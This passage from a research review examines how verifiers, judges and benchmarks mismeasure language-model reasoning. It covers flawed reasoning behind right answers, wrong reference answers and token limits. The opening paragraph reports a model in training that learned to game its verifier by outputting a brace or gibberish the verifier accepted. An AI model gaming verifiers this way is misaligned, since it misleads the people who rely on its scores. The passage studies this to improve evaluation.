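After about 450 training steps, the scores from the fine-tuned verifier jumped, while GPT-4o's scores for the same model's answers later fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to write a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. Training on Skywork-OR1 failed in the same way and ended with a score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for Math-Verify alone.

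Huang and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. One specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 44% of the answers that consisted only of empty symbols, while a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters accepted 0.4%. Verifiers that give a verdict without reasoning first accepted far fewer deceptive answers, and xVerify-0.5B-I, the small verifier that Phan and colleagues used in their corruption experiments, accepted at most 0.4% of the answers in any of the six main kinds.

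Corruption experiments do not train a model against the verifier, so the model has no opportunity to learn to exploit it. But inserting noise or unrelated text can produce broken outputs by accident, and a verifier that accepts an opening brace as a correct answer would count some of them as recoveries. An experimenter can easily test for this by giving the verifier empty and meaningless answers before the experiment.

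### Agreement with a model and agreement with people

Ma and colleagues report a much lower figure for rule-based verification. They sampled 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, had judged correct. On average, the rule-based verifier, built on Math-Verify, marked 22.2% of these answers correct, and the verifier they trained marked 78.7% correct. The rule-based verifier did worst on lists and free text, and it had trouble even with multiple-choice questions when a model wrote out the option instead of its letter.

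These percentages measure agreement with Gemini rather than accuracy, so a verifier that correctly rejected a wrong answer Gemini had accepted would score lower. The trained verifier also learned from Gemini's verdicts, so it may have learned Gemini's mistakes. Because the sample contains only answers that Gemini accepted, a program that accepted everything would score 100%, and the test cannot show how often a verifier accepts wrong answers.

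Rule-based verifiers probably reject many correct answers outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify accepted 47% of the answers labelled correct on WebInstruct-Verified. Their labels also came from a model, but people checked a sample from that dataset. The difference between 47% and 22.2% is hard to interpret because the two groups used different answers and different models to label them.

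Li and colleagues used human labels throughout. Their benchmark has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of university courses or academic competitions. Each question comes with one answer from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Two annotators labelled every answer, and an independent reviewer checked the labels. Two annotators then rechecked 200 questions from each subject. About 45% of the answers were correct.

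Both studies tested the verifier xVerify-3B-Ia. It accepted between 93% and 99% of right answers on the four mathematics collections of Huang and colleagues, but only 57% on the mathematics questions of Li and colleagues. Its accuracy there was still 81%, because most of the answers were wrong and it rejected nearly all of those. In chemistry, it accepted 96% of right answers. The questions, the labels and the amount of text the verifier received all differed between the studies, so the cause of the gap in mathematics is unclear. A verifier's published error rate may therefore not hold for a new set of questions.

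Aggarwal and colleagues used human annotators to settle disagreements between two verifiers, Math-Verify and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They sampled answers to the problems in their own benchmark, taking 100 that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two of eight annotators judged each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 answers on which both gave the same definite verdict. They call this set Principia VerifyBench. o3 was right on 158 of these answers (94%), and Math-Verify was right on the other 10.

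The annotators judged 93 of the 168 answers not equivalent to the reference. o3 was wrong only 10 times in all, so Math-Verify must have accepted at least 83 of these wrong answers. This qualifies the finding that rule-based verifiers are almost never wrong when they accept, which came from questions with simpler answers. The sample does not show how common false accepts are, because the researchers took equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, however often each occurred, and left out every answer on which the verifiers agreed. They also dropped the 32 answers that the annotators could not settle, which may have been the hardest to judge.

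Even a strong model can give inconsistent verdicts. If answer A is equivalent to B, and B is equivalent to C, then A must be equivalent to C. When Aggarwal and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, to compare answers in pairs, its verdicts sometimes broke this rule. The researchers also removed 128 problems from their main benchmark because judgements of the answers varied substantially.

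Experimenters can avoid many of these difficulties by using multiple-choice questions, but the options can help the model find the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions whose answers were mathematical objects. o3's score fell from 69% to 63%, and the score of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, fell from 69% to 56%. Scores should fall somewhat when a model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. In one example in the paper, though, Qwen3-235B had worked backwards from the options, and it made false assumptions without them.

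### Assumptions that the question leaves unstated

People who label answers also have to decide which answers count as equivalent, and they do not always write down their assumptions. Zhao and colleagues' system, AutoVerifier, is designed to learn these assumptions from a verifier's mistakes. It looks for recurring disagreements between a model-based verifier and the labels on 5,000 examples, then drafts a rule that specifies when it applies, how to compare the answers and when to leave the decision to the model. The system turns the rule into code only if rerunning the examples produces no new errors.

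One of these rules accepts a number without a unit if the question has already specified the unit and the answer contains only one final number. For example, if a question asks for a torque in newton metres and the reference is 6.79 Nm, the rule accepts 6.79. If the answer contains several final numbers or an unsupported unit, the code makes no decision.

On four benchmarks, AutoVerifier's verdicts matched the labels 93.1% of the time on average. The same underlying model, GPT-5.4-Mini, reached 91.0% with the benchmarks' standard prompts. Math-Verify averaged 65.8% and exact string matching 57.4%, and on one benchmark exact matching did slightly better than Math-Verify. (One of the four benchmarks is also called VerifyBench, but it is not the one by Li and colleagues.)

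Zhao and colleagues reviewed 80 of the remaining disagreements by hand. They attributed 53 to the labels or to ambiguity in the question, and 27 to the verifier. At this level of accuracy, much of a verifier's measured error may therefore be disagreement about what the question allows. A rule learned from labels also reflects the labellers' assumptions, which may not suit an experimenter who wants, for example, to count a missing unit as an error.

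### When the verifier sees the reasoning

A model-based verifier can receive the whole output instead of the extracted answer, which lets it find an answer that the model did not put in a box or check what a symbol in the answer means. Li and colleagues tested xVerify-9B-C with each kind of input, along with the question and the reference answer. Its accuracy was 89.1% with the extracted answer and 91.0% with the whole output, which averaged about 4,500 tokens. The human labellers had also seen the whole output and could use the intermediate steps to interpret the answer, which may explain some of the gain.

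The reasoning can influence the verdict much more when the verifier has no reference answer. Tu and colleagues asked ten models to judge Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 questions from each of several benchmarks, with and without seeing its reasoning. Another model determined which answers were right by comparing them with reference answers that the judges did not see. When Qwen3-8B judged its own 384 wrong answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it accepted about half without the reasoning and 329 (86%) with it.

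On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the same judge accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers with the reasoning and 12 without it. Its overall accuracy was still higher with the reasoning, at 95% compared with 75%, but 94% of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted everything would have done almost as well.

Tu and colleagues suggest that weak judges accept reasoning that stays coherent after an early mistake. In one example, the question is who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The reasoning places the song on the wrong album, and the rest is a plausible story about the wrong person.

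Stronger judges often became stricter when they saw the reasoning behind an answer. On Natural Questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 110 wrong answers without the reasoning and 29 with it, but the number of right answers it rejected also rose, from 11 to 51 out of 116. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers.

Tu and colleagues also altered the reasoning while keeping the answer the same. Inserting true but irrelevant facts made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, and replacing those facts with false ones strengthened the effect. The verdicts therefore depended partly on the quality of the text before the answer.

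A reference answer should reduce this influence by giving the verifier something definite to compare the final answer with, but it does not eliminate the problem. Huang and colleagues gave verifiers the reference answer in their tests, and some still accepted wrong answers because of the surrounding text. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters accepted 30% of wrong answers that came with a misleading opening, such as a claim to know that the answer is correct.

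In corruption experiments, researchers alter text that could sway the verifier. A verifier that reads the whole trace may reject a correct answer because of an irrelevant paragraph they inserted. The accuracy drop would then include an effect on the verifier as well as any effect on the model. Giving the verifier only the question, the reference and the extracted answer avoids this problem but leads to more extraction errors.

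## Correct answers reached through faulty reasoning

Models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning when nobody has altered their traces. In three recent studies where people graded the reasoning, between 16% and 50% of right answers came with a flawed trace. The range is wide partly because the studies count different things as flaws, from errors that leave the answer unsupported to errors that make no difference to it.

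### Seven routes to a right answer

A model can guess, which works best when only a few answers are plausible. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a study of why wrong reasoning can end in right answers, describes Claude Sonnet 4's attempt to count the pairs of positive numbers (a, b) that satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The model found one pair by trial, reported that some alternatives had failed, and claimed that no other pair works. Its answer, 1, is right. A proof would show that the left side is never smaller than 32ab and equals it only when a = 1/2 and b = 1.

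Two errors can also cancel. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, print a solution to a problem about an intelligence station with four passwords. Each week the station picks one at random from the three it did not use the week before. It uses password A in week 1, and the problem asks for the probability that it uses A in week 7. The solution gives the formula

Pₙ = 1/4 + (9/4)(−1/3)ⁿ

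in which the plus sign should be a minus. When *n* is 7, the power of −1/3 is negative, but the solution treats it as positive. The second sign error undoes the first, and the result is 61/243, which is right.

Sometimes a model seems to start with the answer and fit the steps to it. In another solution from the same study, the model states that the roots of an equation add up to 12 and then tries to prove it. Its partial sums are 1, 5, 9 and about 6.2. These add up to about 21, but the model writes that they add up to about 12, the reference answer. It probably recalled or guessed the 12, though the number's source is not clear from the text alone.

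An unproved leap is similar, except that the answer appears only at the end. One solution to a triangle problem reduces the required quantity to 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), where *x* is an unknown length greater than 5, and then states that this equals 3. The statement is false because the expression is greater than 5 for any such *x*, but 3 is the right answer. In another example, from Wang and colleagues' inference-scaling study, Llama-3.1-70B listed seven steps for solving a problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It carried out none of the calculations and correctly answered 245.

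Another shortcut is to generalise from small cases. One problem asks for all non-negative whole numbers *m* and *n* such that (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) = m². A solution in the study by Guo and colleagues tries *n* from 0 to 6 and finds that only 0 works. It rules out a few larger values by checking whether the greatest common divisor of the two factors is a perfect square. That test is invalid, since 2 × 8 = 16 is a square although the greatest common divisor of 2 and 8 is 2. The solution then concludes, correctly but without proof, that *m* = *n* = 0 is the only possibility.

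A model can also assume a convenient form for the unknown. In one problem, a function satisfies f(0) = 1008 and two inequalities:

f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)

f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5)

The task is to find f(2016)/2016. The solution gets the right answer, 504, but assumes without justification that the function is quadratic. A short valid argument was available. Applying the first inequality three times shows that f(x + 12) − f(x) is at most 6(x + 5), and the second inequality shows that it is at least 6(x + 5). It therefore equals 6(x + 5), which determines f(2016).

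Finally, the error may be in a step that the final answer does not depend on. One physics question from Yeadon and colleagues asks for the amplitude of a wave after it has passed through a slab whose properties change over time. The model misdescribed the wave in a way that affects its phase, but the question did not ask about the phase, and the model's answer for the amplitude was right.

### Are the leaps recalled answers?

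*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* sorts flawed solutions into six categories. The solutions came from a version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained by rewarding correct final answers. Four annotators with undergraduate degrees and substantial training in advanced mathematics read the model's solutions to problems from four benchmarks. A language model drafted the categories, and the annotators could add to them.

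| Category | Example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and asserting a rule for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct expression after confused steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
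| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of *x* | 15 |

The researchers suspected that the model had memorised the answers it reached through miracle steps. To test this, they made it answer without writing any steps and collected up to 64 of its most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 83% of the miracle-step cases and 63% of the other flawed solutions.

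This is weak evidence for memorisation. A list of 64 candidates could include a small whole number by chance, and a model can sometimes work out an easy answer without writing anything. The rate for the other categories is also high, at 63%, so producing an answer without steps does not distinguish miracle steps very well. The researchers describe the result as a correlation, and they did not have the full record of the model's training data, which would be needed to settle the question.

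### How often people find flaws behind right answers

The highest of the three rates comes from Guo and colleagues. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, contains solutions by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, to 204 competition problems. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded the reasoning, and each label went through three rounds of review, each by a different expert.

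The study's models correctly answered 117 (80.1%) of the 146 problems that ask for an answer, and gave sound solutions to 58 (39.7%). The study's other 58 problems ask for a proof and count toward neither figure. All the sound solutions had right answers, so 59 of the 117 right answers, or 50%, came with flawed reasoning. The 60% that a reader might infer from the 39.7% is the share of all 146 problems without a sound solution, including those with wrong answers.

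| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right and sound | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 | 46% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 | 42% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 50% |

In the paper's table, 57.7% of the correct answers from OpenMathReasoning had sound reasoning. The text instead gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions that contain flaws, so it appears to have reversed the figure.

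The rate was lower for Qwen3-4B. In a comparison of human and automatic grading, people judged 152 (38%) of the model's 403 solutions with correct answers to be flawed. The six categories in the earlier table add up to only 131 solutions, or 33%, so both figures are approximate.

The same study also tested stronger models on 32 questions chosen to be misleading. In 32 attempts at each question, Qwen3-4B had reached the right answer at least once, but only through faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning also led to 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Stronger models can therefore make this kind of error too, though these results don't measure how often they do so on ordinary questions, where the rate is probably lower.

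### What repeated sampling does to the rate

Researchers often have a model attempt a problem many times and then select one solution, but this may not filter out faulty reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested several selection methods, including a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) and searches that build a solution one step at a time. Accuracy generally rose with more attempts, both when a program checked the answers and when people also checked the reasoning, but the gap between the two measures remained.

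The gap was larger for pass@N, a score that counts a problem as solved if any of *N* attempts ends with the right answer, because more attempts give a model more chances to be right by luck. For example, a model that cannot solve a problem might still have a 1% chance of reaching the right answer in each attempt. With 256 independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, chance of being right at least once, so pass@N would usually count the problem as solved even though the model never had a valid solution.

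Results for Qwen3-4B on the 2024 AIME problems fit this account. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pass rate was about 58% when only the final answer had to be correct, but 26.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to approve the reasoning. More than half of the problems with a correct answer therefore had no approved solution. Gemini makes mistakes as a judge, so these figures are less certain than the human labels.

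### The 24 physics traces

The lowest of the three rates comes from the newest models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 237 physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, 130 had a correct answer and no errors in the reasoning, 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning, and 83 had a wrong answer. Physicists annotated 174 of the traces. Separately, two language models debated the labels for all 237. The lead researcher then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

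He had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 traces that contained errors but reached the right answer, so the labels for this group are less certain than those for the others. The labelling also used the reference answers, which Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge may have made subtle errors easier to miss in traces that ended correctly. If so, the true count is above 24.

The researchers sorted the 24 errors by their relation to the answer:

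| Relation to the answer | Traces |
|---|---|
| The model repaired the error, or made it while exploring an approach | 8 |
| The error concerned a supplementary claim | 7 |
| The error was numerical or algebraic, but the answer did not depend on it | 7 |
| The argument for the answer failed | 2 |

In one repaired case, the model claimed that a matrix had rank 1. Several steps later it calculated the matrix explicitly, found that the rank was *d*, and reached the correct result. The misdescribed wave is one of the supplementary claims. In one algebraic case, the model included an extra factor that could only be 1 or −1. The factor appeared twice, and the two copies multiplied to 1, so the final expression didn't change.

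Only two traces reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. In one, the question was which group of parameters in a model of a violin would change when a mute was placed on the bridge, and whether the last parameter in the group would go up or down. That parameter was a resonance frequency, which goes down because the mute adds mass. The language model instead based its answer of "down" on a predicted decrease in an amplitude.

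The other question was how many eigenvalues from a theory with extra dimensions of space lie below 14. The model inferred from a symmetry that every nonzero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice, then calculated with an incorrect frequency. The two eigenvalues it treated as equal are actually about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so its count of three, including zero, was correct.

### Two conditional rates

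The 24 traces give two different rates, depending on what one divides by:

P(flawed | right answer) = 24/154 ≈ 16%

P(right answer | flawed) = 24/107 ≈ 22%

The first rate is the chance that a trace is flawed when its answer has passed a perfect check. The second is the chance that a flawed trace reaches a correct answer and so passes. If the traces were independent, the plausible range would be roughly 11% to 22% for the first rate and 16% to 31% for the second. The true ranges are probably somewhat wider, because the three models answered the same 79 questions.

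The first rate depends heavily on how often the model's reasoning is flawed to begin with. Let *f* be the share of all traces that are flawed, and let *r* be the chance that a flawed trace ends correctly. If every sound trace ends correctly, as in the physics data, then

P(flawed | right answer) = fr / (1 − f + fr)

In the physics data, *f* is 45% and *r* is 22%, which gives a rate of 16%. With the same *r*, the rate would fall to 5% for a stronger model that wrote flawed traces 20% of the time, and rise to 47% for a weaker model that wrote them 80% of the time. A low rate can therefore mean that a model seldom reasons badly, even if its bad reasoning is just as likely to end in a right answer.

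For MathOlympiadEval, both inputs are higher. The annotators judged 88 of the 146 solutions flawed, so *f* is 60%. Of those 88, 59 had right answers, so *r* is 67%. If *r* had been 22%, as in physics, the flawed share of right answers would have been about 25% instead of 50%. Most of the difference between the two studies therefore comes from the higher *r*.

### Why published rates differ

Different definitions of a flaw probably explain much of that difference. Guo and colleagues require every step to follow logically from the problem and the earlier steps, so a missing proof makes a solution flawed. The physics rules accept incomplete justifications. Skipping a proof often leaves the answer right, while a false claim is more likely to make it wrong. Counting gaps as flaws will therefore tend to increase the number of flawed traces with right answers.

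Even within the physics data, the rate depends on which errors count. If only the two failed arguments count, 1% of correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. Adding the seven numerical and algebraic errors raises the rate to 6%, adding the seven supplementary claims raises it to 10%, and adding the eight repaired or exploratory errors raises it to 16%.

The password problem shows that the verdict on a solution can depend on the grading criterion. The solution first calculates the probability week by week, correctly reaching 61/243, and uses the faulty formula only as a check. Guo and colleagues class the whole solution as flawed, but a grader who asked whether it contained a valid derivation would have to pass it.

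Wang and colleagues tested one 72-billion-parameter mathematics model on three benchmarks and found that the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning rose with problem difficulty. MathOlympiadEval reports an extreme case, in which none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. When a model can rarely solve a problem through sound reasoning, guesses and shortcuts make up more of its right answers.

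Difficulty is hard to separate from the format of the answer. Olympiad problems often ask for all the functions or numbers with some property, and the proof is the hard part. A model may find the right candidate by trying simple ones, without working out why there are no others. Yeadon and colleagues reduced the risk of correct guesses by leaving out multiple-choice questions, although the violin question still included a choice between up and down.

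The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning also varies between models on the same problems, and larger models do not always have a lower share. On AIME problems, Wang and colleagues found a lower share in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model than in the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often. The physics traces come from much newer models than the olympiad solutions, which may explain some of the gap between 16% and 50%. The studies used different questions and grading rules, so it is unclear how much.

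The measured rate of flawed reasoning can differ by several percentage points between graders on the same traces. Human graders marked 38% of Qwen3-4B's 403 solutions with correct answers as flawed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 46%. Gemini missed 8 of the 152 solutions that people had failed, but it also failed 41 of the 251 that people had passed.

Finally, graders may see only part of what a model wrote. The solutions in MathOlympiadEval average five steps. Reasoning models usually write far more than that before they respond, so the annotators were probably grading a condensed solution. Some of the missing arguments may have been in the longer text. The annotators would still be right to call the written solution incomplete, but that would not show that the model never worked them out.

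### When the errors are harmless

The errors in the physics data seem to be mostly untidy writing, since 22 of the 24 had no effect on the answer, but those in the mathematics studies were often more serious. Guo and colleagues attributed 60% of the flawed solutions in their dataset to logical fallacies and 34% to guessing. In the Qwen3-4B study, annotators considered the errors irrelevant to the outcome in only 15 of the 131 categorised solutions. Some of the others had minor errors, such as dividing by a quantity that turned out not to be zero, but many had no valid argument for the answer.

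The grading rules skew the studies' results in opposite directions. Trivial false remarks count as errors under the physics rules, while the olympiad rules count gaps in the argument, which can be serious. The share of harmless errors in physics would probably have been lower if the researchers had also counted unsupported claims.

An error can also be harmless for one question but not for another. Wang and colleagues print a solution that needs the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculates the sum as about 3.32 instead of about 3.85, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. This number is one term in a continued fraction, a sequence of whole numbers that encodes ∛2. The next term is found by subtracting 3 from the sum, dividing 1 by the remainder and taking the whole-number part of the result. The correct sum gives 1 and the model's sum gives 3, so the same mistake would have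 produced a wrong answer if the problem had asked for the next term.

The same is true of the eigenvalue question. If it had asked how many eigenvalues lie below 11.8, the correct answer would have been two, and a model that treated 11.79 and 11.85 as equal could not have reached it. An error that is harmless on one question is therefore only weak evidence that the method would work on the next.

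Whether these errors matter depends on what the trace is for. Someone who needs only the answer and can check it reliably loses nothing from any of them, including the two failed arguments in physics. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can solve a type of problem can reasonably ignore repaired errors and false side remarks, but guesses, leaps and unproved assumptions should count against the model because they are likely to fail when the problem changes.

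Developers often train models on solutions that reach the correct final answer. A model may also learn any false statements in those solutions, even incidental ones. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on flawed solutions may learn the answers without the reasoning behind them, but their study does not measure how much harm this does.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* provides some evidence that rewarding the reasoning helps. The researchers trained a second version of the model with a reward based on a marking scheme for each problem, instead of on the final answer alone. With Gemini as the judge, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote longer solutions with more checks. These changes would partly cancel out in a simple count of flawed traces, although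 the drop in miracle steps probably matters far more than the rise in other errors.

In corruption experiments, researchers often start from traces that ended in the right answer. If they describe these traces as correct reasoning, they could be wrong for about one in six traces on questions like the physics set, and for about half on olympiad problems. These flawed traces need not distort a measured accuracy drop, as long as the altered and unaltered runs continue from the same traces. They matter more if researchers ask a judge to find the first error, because a trace may already contain an error before the one they inserted.

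## Sound reasoning marked as failure

A valid argument from true premises cannot end in a false conclusion, so any answer derived by sound reasoning is correct. If a trace with sound reasoning is marked as a failure, the cause must be something other than the reasoning. The model may have misstated the answer it derived, or the verifier may have failed to extract or recognise it. The question may allow more than one answer, the reference answer may be wrong, or the output may have reached a length limit before the model finished.

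This fits the physics data of Yeadon and colleagues. In their final labels, every wrong answer came with an error in the trace, although annotators could record a wrong answer with no clearly locatable error. The researchers had already corrected faulty reference answers and dropped ambiguous questions. These labels are not an independent test, because a grader who knows that an answer is wrong has a reason to keep looking for a mistake.

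### Slips, formats and ambiguous questions

A model can derive the right answer and then miscopy it. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) created such cases to test judges by changing only the final answer in 720 solutions that had the right answer, for example by swapping two digits. If the original reasoning was sound, it remained sound up to the altered line. A model that derives 0.175 and reports 0.18 may also fail because of rounding alone, since under the rules of Yeadon and colleagues 0.18 does not necessarily match a reference answer of 0.175.

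Rule-based verifiers reject some equivalent answers, but extraction can also fail because of the required format. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, requires each answer as a Python function. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) limits the function's running time to 30 seconds. A model that finds a correct formula but whose function evaluates it too slowly would presumably get no credit.

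Yeadon and colleagues found an ambiguous question about metal fatigue. It uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a part to the number of loading cycles the part survives, and the solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model could reason correctly from that figure and still be marked wrong. The researchers dropped this question, along with three questions set in imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to determine a unique answer.

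### Wrong reference answers

Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found defective reference answers to 16 of them. They kept 79 questions for the main study and corrected the reference answers to 14 of those. Three models answered each question, so the original references could have affected up to 42 of the 237 verdicts, more than the 24 traces that reached a right answer despite an error. The actual number of wrong verdicts would have depended on how often the models gave the corrected answer.

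A quick check of a benchmark can greatly underestimate its faults. When mathematicians reviewed a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second time for Epoch AI, they found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. The change log does not separate wrong reference answers from faulty questions, so the share of problems with wrong reference answers may be much lower.

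*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction but rankings stayed broadly similar. Wrong reference answers may therefore distort a model's measured accuracy more than its ranking.

Programming benchmarks use tests as the verifier. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public software projects. The model receives the code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). The rate is probably lower in the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI chose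 problems that models often failed, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the full set.

In 49 of the problems, the tests required details of the code that the description did not specify. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical routine, but the tests also cover two other faults that the original programmers had repaired at the same time.

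Tests like these can favour a model that has memorised the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that was not explicitly in the description. The model's trace included the parameter and roughly which software release introduced it. A model that reasoned only from the description would probably have failed.

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem engineers chose most often was weak tests, which can falsely accept an incomplete solution. An audit that starts from frequent failures, as the first one did, is likely to miss such tasks.

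### Outputs that reach the length limit

If a reasoning model reaches its token limit before it gives an answer, the verifier marks the output wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with reinforcement learning, recommends checking how often outputs reached the limit before trusting an accuracy figure.

Taşaltı and colleagues measured how much the token limit can affect accuracy. They had two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each of 30 AIME problems in English 64 times. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, 90% of the smaller model's outputs and 84% of the larger model's were unfinished, and the models' single-attempt accuracies were 10.5% and 16.2%. When the researchers raised the limit to 65,536 tokens, only 9% to 18% of outputs were unfinished, and accuracy rose to 75.4% and 84.5%.

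At the lower limit, the smaller model finished 10.4% of its outputs and the larger model finished 16.1%. Each model's accuracy was almost the same as its share of finished outputs, so nearly every finished output was probably right, and the score mostly measured how often the model finished.

The same limit can also make a useful change look harmful. Taşaltı and colleagues tested the two models with thinking mode off and on, with a limit of 16,384 tokens both times. The figures are averages of the two models' results on the same problems in English and in Turkish translation.

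| Language | Thinking mode | Unfinished outputs | Single-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Off | 27.9% | 55.8% |
| English | On | 86.7% | 13.4% |
| Turkish | Off | 16.6% | 35.7% |
| Turkish | On | 39.9% | 57.2% |

Thinking seems to have lowered the models' accuracy in English because outputs were cut off, rather than because it made the models worse at mathematics. It raised their accuracy in Turkish, where more outputs finished, and the same models did far better in English with a higher output limit.

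The number of tokens needed to finish an answer depends on the model and the problem. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the reasoning model Qwen-3 32B failed to finish on 59.7% of questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, while LLaMA-3.3 70B failed on only 0.5%. Even 32,768 tokens may be too few for difficult problems. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of outputs reached that limit on MATH500, but 7% to 11% of outputs from reasoning models did so on AIME problems.

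An experimenter can look for an adequate token limit by raising it until the scores stop changing. In one test reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved the results on 197 of 512 items and worsened none. In another test, with 1,319 items, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens improved none and worsened one.

An unfinished trace has no conclusion to check, so it can't be classed as sound or refuted. Its steps so far may all be true, or it may contain an early error, or it may repeat itself and never finish, whatever the limit. Someone who needs an answer within a fixed limit can reasonably count all of these as failures, but researchers studying reasoning should record them as a separate outcome.

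### When an alteration looks like lost ability

A short calculation shows how unfinished outputs can inflate the accuracy drop in a corruption experiment. Let *u* be the share of unfinished outputs, *a* the accuracy of the finished ones and *b* the accuracy of the unfinished ones. The measured accuracy is

(1 − u)a + ub

Suppose that *a* is 95% and *b* is zero. If a change raises *u* from 5% to 25%, the measured accuracy falls by 19 points, from about 90% to 71%, even though the model is just as accurate as before when it finishes.

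*b* is not always zero, because an extraction program may find an answer in a partial output. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) studied token limits that cover both the thinking and the answer. With a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K, 99.0% of finished outputs were right, compared with 31.8% of unfinished ones. With a limit of 128 tokens, almost none of the unfinished outputs contained an answer. Two laboratories could therefore score the same unfinished outputs differently if one searches the partial text for an answer and the other accepts only a boxed answer.

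Von Recum and colleagues found that noise and adversarial alterations could lengthen traces by more than 200%. A trace of 6,000 tokens would grow beyond 18,000 and exceed a limit of 16,384. The researchers discarded original traces with unfinished thinking, as well as the longest 2%. This makes the problem less likely, but an altered trace can still exceed the limit when its original did not. A length limit probably doesn't explain the losses after rewording, because rewording shortened the traces.

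Leaving out the unfinished outputs creates a different bias, since a model tends to finish the problems it finds easier. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* reports accuracy for all items, for the items each model finished, and for the items every model finished. A corruption experiment could compare the problems the model finished both with and without the alteration. But if the alteration prevents the model from finishing the hardest problems, this comparison leaves out the cases where the alteration did the most damage. Raising the limit and repeating both conditions is better.

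Another option is to make the model answer before it reaches its token limit. In FrontierMath, a model that reaches 660,000 tokens must submit an answer in its next message, before the hard limit of 1,000,000. This reduces the number of missing answers, but a forced answer may be a guess based on incomplete reasoning.

An alteration can also change the format of the answer. After an inserted paragraph of prose, a model might write "thirty-three pens are left" instead of putting 33 in a box, and the verifier might mark it wrong. Reading a sample of failures from both the altered and unaltered runs would show whether this happened.

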